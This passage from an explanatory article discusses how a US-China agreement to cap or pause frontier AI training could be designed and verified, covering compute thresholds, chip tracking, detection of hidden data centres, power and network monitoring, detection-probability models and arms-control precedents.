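The two sides would also disagree about what to ban. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they would want to continue efficiency research. American officials could object that a more efficient method also lets a developer train a better model on the same chips.

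A cap or pause on large training runs would cost the companies most. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a longer draft published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe.

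The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. It prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the draft would prohibit a new run of that size. The United States and China would lead the council that ran the agreement, and each could also gather its own evidence of cheating.

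The draft would eventually apply to all countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in just six months or so, and that if only the US and China paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Companies could still sell their current models under the cap, but they would lose much of the growth investors expect and Anthropic needs to meet its spending commitments. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and perhaps expose secrets to inspectors. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

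China would probably want more chips in return, since looser export controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Verification could make that request easier to grant. Baker and colleagues suggest that American officials could replace broad bans with narrower rules if they could check how buyers used exported chips, which would let American companies sell more. Nvidia could therefore profit from the same agreement that reduced Anthropic's growth.

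### How inspectors would check a cap on training

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. Baker and colleagues break this into four questions: whether the declared work produced the developer's models, whether those models comply with the rules, whether the declared work accounts for all the work done in known data centres, and whether there are any hidden data centres. Anyone trying to cheat would exploit whichever question inspectors were worst at answering.

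Checking an agreement would start with counting the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that inspectors could follow new chips from the factory because so few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory those processors need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China would have to open its own chip factories to inspectors too.

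Chips that companies have already sold are harder to count. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million might remain unaccounted for.

Officials could practise verifying an agreement by enforcing today's export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspections of data centres, including live tours directed by an auditor, as relatively established. Audits of how much compute cloud companies supply to each customer are newer. American officials could use these methods to look for smuggled chips even without an agreement with China.

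Inspectors would also have to search for undeclared data centres. They can usually find a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in satellite images, because it uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual on such a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

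Electricity records have similar limits, because factories and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Whether this matters depends on the cap, which other proposals set at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each cap, assuming every H100 runs at 40% of its maximum speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second.

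| Cap | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

A cheater could break the strictest cap in a month using a site that satellites would probably miss, while breaking the loosest cap within a year would take about 100,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues try to prevent hidden violations by banning groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could not find groups that small from above, so they would need records or informants.

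A looser cap is easier to check but allows more dangerous training. It would become less useful over time, because better methods produce more capable models from the same compute. Governments would have to keep lowering it, and eventually it would cover training runs too small for them to detect.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know about a data centre, they can visit it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, but it takes a lot of labour and is not continuous. Inspectors also can't tell from the outside whether a chip is training a model or answering customers' questions.

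Power meters can help detect hidden training runs. During training, thousands of chips usually calculate and exchange results in step, which gives their power use a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test that used a meter outside the chips to find this kind of training hidden in declared customer work. The test caught most of the hidden runs within a day. A developer might try to avoid detection by using a training method in which the chips coordinate less often.

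Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors could compare it with what the developer had declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world instead. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work on computers both sides trusted and check that the results matched. Engineers could add some of these devices to existing data centres, but Baker and colleagues say the methods have unsolved technical problems. The methods also don't help to find hidden sites.

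Security features inside chips could record the chips' work for confidential analysis. In principle, this would leave the smallest margin of error, but Chinese officials might suspect back doors in Nvidia's chips, and American officials might suspect them in Huawei's. Governments might also have to replace older chips that weren't secure enough.

Whistleblowers, interviews and spies require the least new technology. A large secret training run would involve many people, and any of them could report it. Whether anyone did would depend on how many people knew and how loyal they were. A Chinese engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors could face severe punishment. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's permission to operate, but other countries would struggle to check their evidence.

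Baker and colleagues count six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Using several is better because each can catch what another misses. If six independent layers each had a 30% chance of detecting a violation, there would be an 88% chance that at least one detected it. The real figure would be lower if one trick, such as hiding a whole data centre, defeated several layers at once. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

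### How much detection is enough?

An agreement can work even if inspectors would miss many violations. Gan gives an example with invented values for a pause between two countries. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2, unless the other finds out in time and resumes development, in which case both get 1. If p is the chance of discovery in time, keeping the pause is at least as good as cheating when

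2.5 ≥ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2

This requires at least a 32% chance of detecting a violation, which two independent methods could provide if each had a 20% chance. At 32%, a country that cheated anyway would still escape detection 68% of the time. A government that thought a single violation could be catastrophic would want a much higher chance of detection.

Inspectors would have less time to discover a violation the longer the pause lasted. Both countries would keep adding compute, so a follower that broke the agreement later would need less time to catch up with the leader. In Gan's model, it would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspecting fast enough would therefore cost more as the pause went on.

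After about 19 months of a pause, adequate monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth. If monitoring were half as expensive, the pause could last almost 32 months, and if it were twice as expensive, the countries would not agree to a pause at all. A plan by the AI Futures Project calls for a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. If China accepted a limit on new chips, that limit could help a pause last longer.

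Gan's dates depend on the invented values and on the assumption that overtaking the leader is enough to win. In one simulation, a follower cheated from the start of a three-year pause and overtook the leader, but the leader still reached the most advanced stage first after resuming development. If only the final result mattered, the follower would have gained much less by cheating.

### What arms control and environmental treaties can teach

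Gan borrows from a 1989 American assessment of nuclear arms control, which separated the tasks of collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and responding in time. All three apply to AI, but the time to respond would shrink more quickly if compute kept growing as fast as Gan assumes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency tracks declared nuclear material, inspects sites, and uses cameras, satellites and environmental samples. Counting chips resembles tracking nuclear material, but a trained model leaves no traces in the soil or air, and its owner can copy it. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

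Another difference, according to Edelman, is that private companies did most of the work of inventing AI, with help from universities, so governments have never had a monopoly on it. AI inspectors would have to enter businesses whose competitors would pay to learn what the inspectors saw.

Gan also cites the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. An AI pause might be easier to arrange in one respect, because only two countries would need to agree at first. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products, while a frontier developer has nothing obvious to sell in place of a better model.

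### Research that rivals could share

Much of the equipment for verification still needs development, and American and Chinese researchers could do some of that work together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines how such cooperation could harm a country. It could speed up AI progress everywhere, help the rival more than the country itself, expose secrets, or let a partner hide a back door in something both use.

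Some kinds of safety research carry more of these risks than others. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it safer, but also more capable. Tests of whether a model can help make weapons may reveal sensitive knowledge about those weapons. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation.

Cold War cooperation on nuclear weapons offers precedents. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, the United States also gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations, which were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the product, and companies would be reluctant to give competitors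 a method that customers valued.

Power meters and network taps avoid much of this problem, since improving them does not help anyone train a better model. Joint development would also let each side examine the design, although both would still have to check the finished devices for back doors. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and exercises in which experts try to defeat the equipment. A developer could host either in its own data centre without giving up any customers.

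The researchers could build on existing collaboration between the two countries. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of those papers have no foreign co-author.
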